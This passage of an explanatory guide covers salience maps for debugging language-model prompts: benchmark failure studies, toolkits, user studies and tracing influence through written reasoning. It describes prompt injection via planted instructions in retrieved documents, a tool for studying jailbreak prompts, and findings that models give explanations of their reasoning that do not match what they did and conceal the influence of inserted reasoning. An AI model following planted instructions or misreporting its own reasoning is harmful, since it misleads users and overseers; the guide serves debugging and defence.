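| Remove the calculator annotations | more focused | still wrong |

A new salience map therefore doesn't replace checking the new answer. The examples are single illustrations that the tool's developers chose and ran on small models from 2024. The tutorial doesn't test the edits on other customers or sums, although it says the effect of moving the principles would need to appear across multiple test examples.

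### Failures on four benchmarks

In April 2026, Tan and colleagues published a broader test. They started from failures of open-weight models on four benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a ban on commas; EvalPlus, which contains coding tasks; MATH, which contains mathematics problems; and GAIA2, in which an agent uses simulated apps such as a calendar.

Each map was meant to show why the model produced a wrong token instead of a correct alternative, so the researchers first had to identify both tokens. Four large language models independently proposed the first token at which the reply went wrong, and human annotators checked their proposals. In an agent task, this could be the first token in the name of the wrong tool. On the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, at least two of the four models picked exactly the same token in 56–74% of cases, and at least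 two picked tokens within three positions of each other in 87–89%.

To choose the alternative token, the researchers first checked the model's own ten most probable tokens. If none would have led to a better continuation, they checked the top ten from a larger model in the same family, and if that failed, they chose a token by hand. They excluded most failures before computing any salience maps.

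| Benchmark | Failures that qualified | Excluded for lack of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| EvalPlus | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| MATH | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| GAIA2 | 17.0% | 68% |

On EvalPlus, the researchers excluded a further 43% because they couldn't identify where the reply first went wrong. The published figures are not fully consistent. For example, the exclusions listed for IFEval would leave 13.5% of the failures, not the reported 20.8%.

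The researchers computed each map with AttnLRP. When a map didn't explain the error, they built an attribution graph, which has a node for each token at each layer of the model. The connections show how much relevance passes from one node to another, so a reader can see where in the model an influence grows or fades.

IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH provided 57 usable failures. The map alone showed the cause of 34 of them, or 60%. The researchers needed the graph for the other 23, and it didn't explain all of them. The percentages in the table imply that the 57 came from about 240 failures, so the map alone explained roughly one in seven of all failures on these benchmarks. It might also have explained some of the excluded failures, but the researchers had no suitable pair of tokens to test for those.

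The paper only charts how many failures the graph explained and how many neither the map nor the graph explained, but its figures on annotator agreement allow a rough estimate. In the first round of labelling, the map or the graph explained 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. The share was lowest on MATH because the error often arises in a calculation. In one case, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 as the second decimal digit of 1.0175 to the power of 20. As with the snack booth, finding the relevant numbers in the text doesn't explain why the model miscalculated. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this would require tracing individual neurons.

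Whether a map "explains" an error is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on which of the three outcomes applied in 71% of cases on IFEval but only about half on MATH and EvalPlus. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of coding cases, the only task for which the researchers report a later figure. Two developers could therefore easily draw different conclusions from the same map.

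### Underweighted and overweighted tokens

Tan and colleagues sorted the explained failures into two patterns. In the first, the model gives too little weight to relevant tokens, as in the Shakespearean itinerary without commas. The word "commas" should have had a clearly negative score in the small Qwen3 model but didn't.

In the same example, AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas" than a plain gradient did, while the gradient highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". But on a map without signs, a bright colour on "commas" shows only that the word affected the model's choice. The developer needs the sign to know whether the word made a comma more or less likely.

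The second pattern is too much weight on irrelevant tokens. One coding task is to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*. The numbers can come in either order, so the loop has to start from the smaller one. After writing "for num in range", the 0.6-billion-parameter model continued with "(a" instead of the correct "(min". The map gave a high score to the "(a" in the function's first line, which the model had apparently copied. The 8-billion-parameter version gave that token much less weight.

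Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In a check of 20 instruction-following failures, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% only overweighting, and 25% both. When the model could reason before answering, the shares were 58%, 10.5% and 31.5%.

The patterns suggest different edits. A developer could try moving an underweighted instruction closer to the question or stating it more explicitly, and removing or rewording overweighted text. For the coding error, a reasonable first attempt would be to add a sentence saying that *a* may be larger than *b*. Tan and colleagues didn't test these kinds of edits.

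One failure shows what the graph can add. A prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to first repeat the request word for word and then answer. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of beginning the answer with "<<". On the input map, "First" pushed towards the error, while "<<" and "brackets" pushed clearly against it. It wasn't obvious why the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", making "First" about 190 times as probable.

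In the graph, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grew at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" rose from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" did so only at layers 22 and 24, so "First" ended with the higher relevance.

The layer numbers describe the competition inside the model in more detail, but they are of little use to a developer who can only change the prompt. The input map already pointed to "First", the first word of the instruction that follows the request. The model had probably kept copying past the end of the request. A developer could test this by putting the request in quotation marks to mark where the copying should stop.

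The input map didn't explain 23 of the failures. An appendix describes an attempt to sort these into types by the shape of their graphs, but they didn't form clearly separate groups, so for now someone has to read each graph.

### What masking and larger models show

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted tokens contributed to the errors. They took 60 failures at random from the four benchmarks and masked tokens in order of score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

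| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| An earlier version of LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that the top tokens supported the error, but weaker evidence that masking them repairs the prompt, even though the paper calls the last column the "fix rate". The test counts any change away from the wrong token, even if the new token is also wrong. The masked tokens can include words that the model wrote itself, which a developer can't edit in the prompt. Masking also can't strengthen an underweighted instruction, which is the fix needed for the most common pattern. The researchers report no results for masking tokens in random order, so we don't know how many randomly chosen tokens would have to be masked to flip these errors.

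Larger models corrected most of the instruction-following failures. On average, the instruction text did not push the 0.6-billion-parameter model away from the wrong token, but it clearly did so in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions. The scores for the task description and for the model's own earlier words moved in the same direction. Where the larger models still made the error, the scores hardly changed with size. Similar shifts occurred during the training of Olmo-3-7B, mostly in the early stages.

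A small model may give too little weight to an instruction that a larger one follows. A developer who computes salience maps on a smaller model than the product uses should first check that both models make the same mistake on the same prompt.

Microsoft has released the code for these experiments as *Debug-XAI*. It includes a browser interface for exploring the graphs and supports several open-weight model families, including Qwen3, Llama and Gemma 3. Microsoft hasn't released the prompts or the failed replies, so other researchers can't check the annotators' labels without recreating the cases.

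### Choosing a toolkit

Sequence Salience is easy to start with, but it hasn't had a new release for almost two years. Google released the package that contains it on December 20, 2024 (*lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024), and that version was still the newest on the official package page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, in November 2026. PAIR's repository, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes the project as "under active development by a small team". Developers can add other models, but the model families with ready-made support in the 2024 paper are now old.

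*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit specifically for models that generate text. It offers gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, as well as occlusion, which hides part of the input. It can also explain why a model generated one output rather than another. The Inseq project released version 0.7.0, with interactive visualisations, in February 2026.

Captum covers PyTorch models in general and includes LIME, Shapley-based methods and Integrated Gradients. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* describes the features added for prompts. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 improved these features, and the next major version will start phasing out Captum Insights, the package's visual interface. Anaconda's *captum* gives the package's last update as April 2026.

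IBM's ICX360 is the only one of the five designed to work with text output alone. Wei and colleagues describe three methods. MExGen can work from text or log-probabilities. CELL replaces a few words of the prompt at a time, looking for a small edit that changes the reply in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original. The edit it finds has already been tested, though only on one prompt. Token Highlighter computes gradients for a reply that the developer supplies. To study a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, a developer can enter a compliant opening such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" and see which sentence in the prompt influences it most.

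*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application built on Inseq for people without specialist knowledge. It analyses one model, OLMo-2 7B, and uses a second model to describe each salience map in plain language. An automatic check confirmed 181 of the 204 claims in these descriptions. The check compares the descriptions with the maps but doesn't test whether the maps are faithful to OLMo-2. In a study, 18 computer science students gave the map page the lowest rating for ease of use.

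| Toolkit | Access to the model | Methods | Latest dated release, update or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Salience | weights | gradient norm, gradient times input | release, December 2024 |
| Inseq | weights | gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion | release, February 2026 |
| Captum | model run by the developer | Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley-based methods | package update, April 2026 |
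| ICX360 | text, log-probabilities or weights, depending on the method | MExGen, CELL, Token Highlighter | paper, November 2025 |
| ELIA | weights of OLMo-2 7B | gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, with written descriptions | paper, February 2026 |

For a closed model, a developer can use either ICX360's text-based methods or the removal tools covered earlier, such as PIZZA. For an open-weight model, Inseq is probably the best starting point, since it is recent and supports contrastive targets. The developer still has to check which tokens the software scores by default.

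### Tracing a claim to a retrieved document

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. When such an assistant makes a false claim, the developer needs to know which retrieved passage, if any, the claim came from. The developer should use the sentence containing the claim as the target, keep the reply before it fixed, and score each passage as a segment.

MExGen suits this task because Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed it for answers based on long documents. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq* describes an Inseq command that first finds the parts of the output that depend on the context, then traces them back to the context. This could help when the developer doesn't yet know which claims came from the documents.

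The repair depends on what the developer finds:

- If one passage has a high score and contains the false claim, the document is wrong or out of date, and the developer should correct or remove it.
- If the passage is correct, the model has misread it. A clearer wording or a shorter extract may help.
- If several passages have moderate scores, they may contain the same claim. The developer should remove all of them together before deciding that none matters.
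- If no passage has a high score, the model may have relied on its training. The developer can run the question without any documents and see whether the claim is still there.

Documents can also contain instructions, which an assistant may follow as if they came from the developer. An attacker can plant such text on a web page or in an email, a technique called prompt injection. If the shop assistant told customers to call an unfamiliar phone number, the developer would select that sentence and compute salience scores for the retrieved passages.

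Given the results in *TracLLM*, a good first step is to give the model each passage on its own. If that finds nothing, the developer should try groups of passages, in case the attack is split between two of them.

The developer can then confirm the source with two runs. The first removes the suspected passage, along with any copies, to check that the phone number disappears. The second adds the passage to a prompt that previously worked, to check whether the number appears. If removing the passage fixes the fault but adding it to the other prompt doesn't reproduce it, the passage probably needs something else in the original prompt, such as a second passage or a particular question. Removing the passage fixes this case, but the assistant may still follow instructions in other documents.

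### A procedure for testing hypotheses

The tools and cases above give the developer a hypothesis. The following procedure tests it on several inputs, because an edit that corrects one reply may not help with similar questions or may break other replies.

1. Collect about ten inputs that produce the fault and ten related inputs that the model handles correctly. Set a few of each aside.
2. Run each remaining input several times, or always take the most probable token, to see how often the fault occurs without any edit.
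3. Choose one faulty reply and select the first words that are wrong. If there is a clear alternative, use a contrastive target.
4. Compute the map with signs. Note the bright segments, read the lines next to them, and look for instructions that should matter but have little colour.
5. Write down one hypothesis and what should happen if it is true, for example "listing the hours by day will correct the Sunday answers".
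6. Make only that edit and run all the inputs again, using the model in the product.
7. Make a control edit of similar size to a segment with little colour, and run the inputs once more.
8. If the edit works and the control doesn't, try the edit on the inputs set aside in step 1. Otherwise, return to step 4 with another hypothesis.

The control edit matters because any change in wording can affect a model's output. If rewording an unrelated sentence corrects as many replies as the intended edit, the correction is little evidence for the hypothesis. Testing inputs that already worked matters too, because an edit that makes one instruction more prominent could make the model less likely to follow another.

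For the shop assistant, the developer might use ten questions about Sundays and ten about weekdays. These invented results would support the hypothesis that the grouped opening hours caused the error:

| Version of the prompt | Sunday answers correct | Weekday answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hours listed day by day | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Greeting reworded (control) | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

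The rise from three to four with the control could easily be chance, but the rise to nine is much harder to explain that way. The remaining wrong answer may have a different cause, so the developer should compute a new map for it with the edited prompt. For example, if the question was about a public holiday that falls on a Sunday, the prompt may not contain the right hours, and changing the emphasis would not add them.

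## Whether salience helps people predict and correct a model

Even a faithful salience map is useful only if its reader learns something from it. Studies need to test separately whether people like the map, whether it helps them predict the model better, and whether it helps them repair faults faster. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The developer of the shop assistant might enjoy using the map and still be unable to say which other questions will get the wrong time. Even a developer who can predict those errors may take just as long to find an edit that prevents them as without the map.

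### What practitioners think of explanation tools

People often rate a new salience tool well after trying it in a short study, as the ten users of CafGa did, but those who use explanation methods at work seem less satisfied. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who had experience with explaining language models and similar software. Eleven of them (73%) reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. The interviewees mainly wanted faithful, simple explanations, and they found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good. With so few interviewees, the percentage is only a rough guide to opinion elsewhere.

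*From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari and colleagues, 2023) describes a qualitative study of 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they met nearly identical obstacles when they used interpretability methods to analyse models. These obstacles came from formulating the problem, the social nature of the investigations, and the lack of standard practices across teams with different jobs. Readers should recognise the first of these from Nguyen's five settings.

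The researchers then showed early designs to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who need regular help with these methods while they work. The study covers interpretability methods in general, so it can't show how much salience maps helped anyone.

### Trusting a plot without understanding it

Satisfied users who trust a tool they misread can be a bigger problem than dissatisfied users, who may at least be cautious. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data was a table with columns such as age and education, not text. Some participants used SHAP, a software package that estimates a Shapley value for each column. The others used a model that adds up a separate curve for each column,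 which users can inspect.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four participants noticed something wrong. Another accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

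Another problem was that two columns recorded the same information about education, so they could split the credit for a prediction, as two copies of an instruction in a prompt could. Three of the 11 participants noticed the duplication.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the column names in the plots so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

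A salience map over a prompt may be easier to check than these plots, because the developer can read the highlighted sentence. But readable text also makes it easier to invent an explanation for why the sentence mattered.

Experienced users can misjudge explanations too. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on data about Titanic passengers. Novices tended to treat the plots as the truth about the model. Experts often ignored them, and several blamed SHAP for faults that were in the data or the model. Novices answered 81% of the questions about the data and model correctly and experts 74%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Everyone had access to SHAP, so the study can't show whether it helped.

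### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test asks people to predict the model. Researchers show them a question and the model's answer, then ask what the same model will say to a related question. They repeat this with an explanation of the first answer and calculate the gain:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reported such a test with 28 volunteers. GPT-4 explained its own answers to yes-or-no questions, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. The researchers produced the follow-up questions in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each, with and without explanations.

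| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Assumption reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| All questions | 0.614 | 0.634 |

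Overall, people made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 with the explanations, which could be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from considering the questions a second time, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase.

Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a convincing detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

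The study shows that confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy, so asking people whether a map helped them, as the evaluation of CafGa did, can't establish that they understand the model better. The study's other results don't carry over directly to salience maps, because a written explanation contains claims that can persuade a reader, while a map only colours existing text. Maps might raise confidence less, or improve predictions more.

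*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published by the same two researchers in June 2026, compared salience scores directly with written explanations, but the predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of a person. Three open-weight models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. For each pair, GPT-5-mini had to predict each model's answer to the second question.

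The researchers turned salience scores from MExGen into sentences, for example by stating that the most important token was "Arthur" or by quoting the highest-scoring sentence of the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
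| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top evidence reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The large gain for sentences is hard to interpret because the prompts for GPT-5-mini left out the passage. Quoting a sentence from it both showed what had influenced the first answer and supplied text that might answer the second question. A random sentence added 4.5 points for Llama, so extra text alone probably accounts for part of the gain. The choice of sentence also mattered, since the top one added 16.9 points. But when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, the top sentence added only 3.9 points.

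The reasoning written before the answer has a similar problem. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's answers, but it also added an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions rather than about Llama's specific behavior.

The result for tokens is weak evidence against salience maps, because GPT-5-mini received one isolated word, while a developer sees every token in context.

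A language model may also be a poor substitute for a human reader. In the January study, Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Written explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker model's by about 30, averaged over explanations from three models. People's accuracy rose by 2 points. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. We therefore can't infer from the June figures how much a person would gain from a salience map.

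### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A model's behavior is hardest to predict when it relies on something the developer hasn't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a spurious cue and trained others on images without one. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In X-rays of hands, for instance, a hospital tag appeared only on images from one age group, so a model could learn to predict age from the tag instead of the bones.

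The researchers compared the maps for both kinds of model under different conditions:

- When the image contained a visible cue such as the tag, and the researchers knew to look for it, the salience methods could detect it. They were less effective for a blurred background.
- When the image didn't contain the cue, comparing maps from the faulty and normal models could not conclusively reveal the fault.
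- When the image contained the cue but the model didn't rely on it, the maps could still highlight it and raise a false alarm.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw gradient-based salience maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. The salience maps didn't help people in either group, warned or unwarned. There was evidence of a benefit only for one of the other explanations, which tests the model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance, and only when participants had been warned and the cue was visible.

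Prompt debugging is easier in one respect, because the developer usually starts from a wrong reply, so the input already contains whatever triggered the error. The second condition is closer to checking a prompt before release. Suppose the shop assistant gives the wrong hours only when a customer mentions a delivery. A developer who computes maps for ten questions that never mention deliveries will see nothing unusual, however faithful the maps are. The developer needs varied test questions to expose the fault before a map can help explain it.

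*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation can detect an unknown cue, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may be effective. But a difference that shows up in a score may still be too subtle for a person to notice.

### Repairing faults faster

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could use salience maps to choose which parts of a prompt to refine, "greatly enhancing the efficiency of prompt engineering". Their evidence is their masking test, which involved no developers, so it doesn't show that anyone would find a working edit sooner with the maps. The case studies by the tool's creators also don't show how long a developer would have taken without the map.

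*From Attribution to Action* (2026) comes closer by having people correct two faults, one caused by misleading text in an image and the other a gender bias. Participants used salience scores for components inside a model and then strengthened or weakened those components, a technique called activation steering. Everyone corrected both faults, so we can't tell from the results whether one tool works better than another. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or found the component responsible. Trial and error was enough, as it often is with prompts, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

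Other tools may help after a developer has edited a prompt, whereas a salience map is supposed to suggest which edit to make. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Spotlight, which compares many replies to an old prompt with many replies to a new one. It looks for groups of tokens that are systematically more common in one set, so that the user can ignore differences due to random sampling. In one demonstration, changing a doctor's surname in a prompt drastically changed how often the doctor in the resulting stories was a man or a woman. The researchers also report that the token patterns Spotlight found helped people in a user study understand such differences.

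As of late 2026, no published controlled trial appears to have compared prompt repair with and without a salience map, so the claim that maps speed up repairs is untested.

### The trial that is needed

A suitable trial would give developers faulty prompts and randomly assign each attempt at a repair to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| No map | the prompt, the wrong reply, and an editor that can rerun the prompt |
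| Real map | the same editor with a salience map |
| Shuffled map | the same editor with the map's colours moved to random segments |

The shuffled map matters because any colouring might make developers reread the prompt more carefully. If the real map beats no map but does no better than the shuffled one, the scores themselves aren't helping. The shuffled map would also measure over-trust through the time developers lose following meaningless colours. A fourth condition could let developers ask a strong language model to find the fault, since many would probably do that anyway.

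The prompts should contain different kinds of planted fault, such as a wrong time in a sample answer, an unwanted instruction that appears twice, and two instructions that conflict. In a few cases, the prompt should be sound but the model unable to do the task, like the small model that couldn't subtract $105 from $1,000. These cases would show whether a salience map leads people to keep editing text that isn't at fault. The developers shouldn't know what kind of fault to expect.

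A repair should count only if it corrects related questions that the developer hasn't seen and doesn't break answers that were already right. The main results would be the share of prompts repaired within a time limit, the time taken and the number of edits tried. The time should include computing and reading the map, because a slow map could take more time than it saves. Before each rerun, developers should also predict whether their edit will work and state how confident they are, so that the trial tests whether maps improve prediction as well as repair.

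The tasks need to be hard enough to avoid another perfect success rate. Suppose developers without a map repair half of the prompts within 20 minutes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the 5% significance level. A standard calculation gives about 170 attempts in each condition. If each developer worked on six different prompts, two in each condition, the study would need about 85 developers. The exact number would depend on how much the developers and prompts differ, but a study with 10 or 20 people would probably miss an improvement of this size.

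## Why a salience map is not an account of reasoning

A developer who finds the right sentence with a salience map still doesn't know what the model did with it. The sentence might have supplied a fact, a format to copy or a number for a calculation, and it could have the same colour in all three cases.

### From location to computation

The argument that a map doesn't explain reasoning has two premises:

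1. A salience map assigns a number to each input token, for one chosen target.
2. Different computations can use the same tokens to the same degree.

It follows that a map alone can't identify the computation. The first premise is simply what a map is. The second needs an example.

Suppose one model answers every question about opening hours with the first time in the prompt, while another answers with the earliest time. Both rules are wrong, and both produce "nine" for the shop prompt.

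| Version of the prompt | First time listed | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| Nine on weekdays, ten on Sundays | nine | nine |
| "nine" removed | ten | ten |
| "ten" removed | nine | nine |
| Sunday hours moved to the front | ten | nine |
| "nine" replaced with "eleven" | eleven | ten |

A method that removes tokens tests only the first three rows and a version with neither time, in which neither model can copy a "nine". Leave-one-out and Shapley values therefore give both models the same map, with a score of 1 for "nine" and 0 for "ten". But moving the Sunday hours to the front corrects only the first model's answer.

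A model could get 36 + 59 by adding the columns and carrying the 1, by estimating the total and then fixing the last digit, or by recalling the answer from training. The answer depends on both numbers in every case, so both are salient. If the output is the sum itself, its slope with respect to each number is 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the numbers scores of 36 and 59. A network that added in a different way but always gave the same output would get the same scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation might distinguish the two networks, but only a reader who knew how each one is built could interpret the difference.

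Maps can still rule out some computations. If the target is the last digit of 95, only the 6 and the 9 should matter. For the first digit, all four input digits should matter, because the 6 and the 9 produce the carry. A model whose first digit never depends on the 6 and the 9 can't be handling carries. Many methods would pass this check, though, and they can fail on different sums. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a one-layer transformer that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through four digits. Its maps for ordinary sums could look the same as those of a model that handles every carry.

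### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, completed "calc: 36+59=". They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other looked up the last digit in a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95.

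The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the answer given in that conversation and found the same internal steps as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learning to add through a separate process that needn't produce the same method.

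A salience map that highlights 36 and 59 correctly shows where the information came from. But it fits both accounts equally well, so it is not evidence for or against the carrying account.

The model also used the memorised table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One citation gave the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, and the model had to predict the year, 1995. The internal unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active, apparently because the model was adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced that unit with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A salience map of this example would presumably highlight the journal's name and the volume number, and most readers would wrongly guess that the model remembered the citation.

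### Influence that passes through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it is harder to tell even which parts of the prompt influenced the answer, because the prompt also affects the answer through the reasoning. Scoring the generated reasoning in the salience map can lead readers into the self-attribution fallacy, but holding that reasoning fixed leaves out the prompt's influence through it.

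CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, adds the direct and indirect influence together:

1. Use any salience method to score how much each earlier token influenced each generated token. The experiments use sentences instead of tokens to save computation.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the others so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Treat the scores as arrows in a graph, each pointing from an earlier token to a later one.
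4. For each path from a prompt token to the answer, multiply the scores along the path. Add up the results for all the paths.

Suppose the answer draws 0.1 directly from a prompt token P and 0.9 from a generated token G. G itself draws 0.8 from P and 0.2 from another prompt token, Q.

| Token | From P | From Q | From G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The total influence of P on the answer is then

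$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

Q gets the remaining 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A map of direct influence alone would give P 0.1 and Q nothing. For longer reasoning, let $A$ be the matrix of all the direct scores. $A^2$ then covers the paths with one token in between, $A^3$ those with two, and so on, and the sum has a short form:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five underlying salience methods. In one dataset, the model had to list three of nine facts. Another had arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real sentences. The third, MorehopQA, has questions that require combining facts from a long passage and then taking a further step, such as counting the letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first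 name.

On the word problems, the researchers measured coverage, the fraction of the real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the salience. In a problem with three real sentences, each would need between 17% and 50% to count. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The table shows results for two of the underlying methods.

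| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, direct only | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Sentence removal with CAGE | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, direct only | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients with CAGE | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The gain depended heavily on the underlying method. Coverage also assumes the model should rely on all the real sentences about equally, which makes it partly a test of plausibility. The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE beat the direct maps in all 120, with average improvements of 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

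However, the normalisation in step 2 discards everything that counted against the answer, so the Sunday hours in the shop example would not appear in the contrastive map.

Because the scores for each generated token add up to 1, CAGE eventually attributes all the influence on a single target token to the prompt. If the model wrote a false fact from memory, CAGE would still attribute it entirely to the prompt. A developer therefore can't tell from the total whether the prompt mattered much.

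Multiplying the scores also assumes that influence passes through the reasoning in fixed proportions. Suppose P strongly affected how the model worded G, but any other wording would have led to the same answer. Removing P would then change G but not the answer, even though CAGE gives P a score of 0.82. To find P's real effect on the answer, the developer has to remove P and let the model write new reasoning.

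Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a direct reading of the model's internal computation. They defend the normalisation because the sums can otherwise explode or keep changing sign. On 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B, dropping the rule that scores add up to 1 made the deletion results worse for sentence removal (from 0.186 to 0.212, where lower is better). It made them slightly better for a method that multiplies attention by Integrated Gradients (from 0.351 to 0.346), although Walker and Ewetz say that relaxing the rules consistently hurts.

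In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a better map still led to a claim about reasoning. The model listed three facts from its prompt, and the researchers used CAGE to explain the second and third. CAGE also gave some salience to the prompt sentence the model had used for the first fact, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of used facts to avoid repeating them. That may be right, but copying the format of the first item could produce the same score. Avoiding a repeat might also produce a negative score, which CAGE removes.

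Adding up every path can matter a lot when many weak paths carry the evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a related method for models that read both images and text. In one photograph, the important clue was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st when the researchers followed only the strongest path through the reasoning, and 2nd when they added up all the paths. The final ranking leads the developer to the cap but doesn't show what the model inferred from it.

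### What written reasoning leaves out

One could instead read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Unlike the explanation that Claude gave after adding 36 and 59, this reasoning is part of the model's input and can influence what follows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasoning affected the outputs, but the models didn't disclose its influence.

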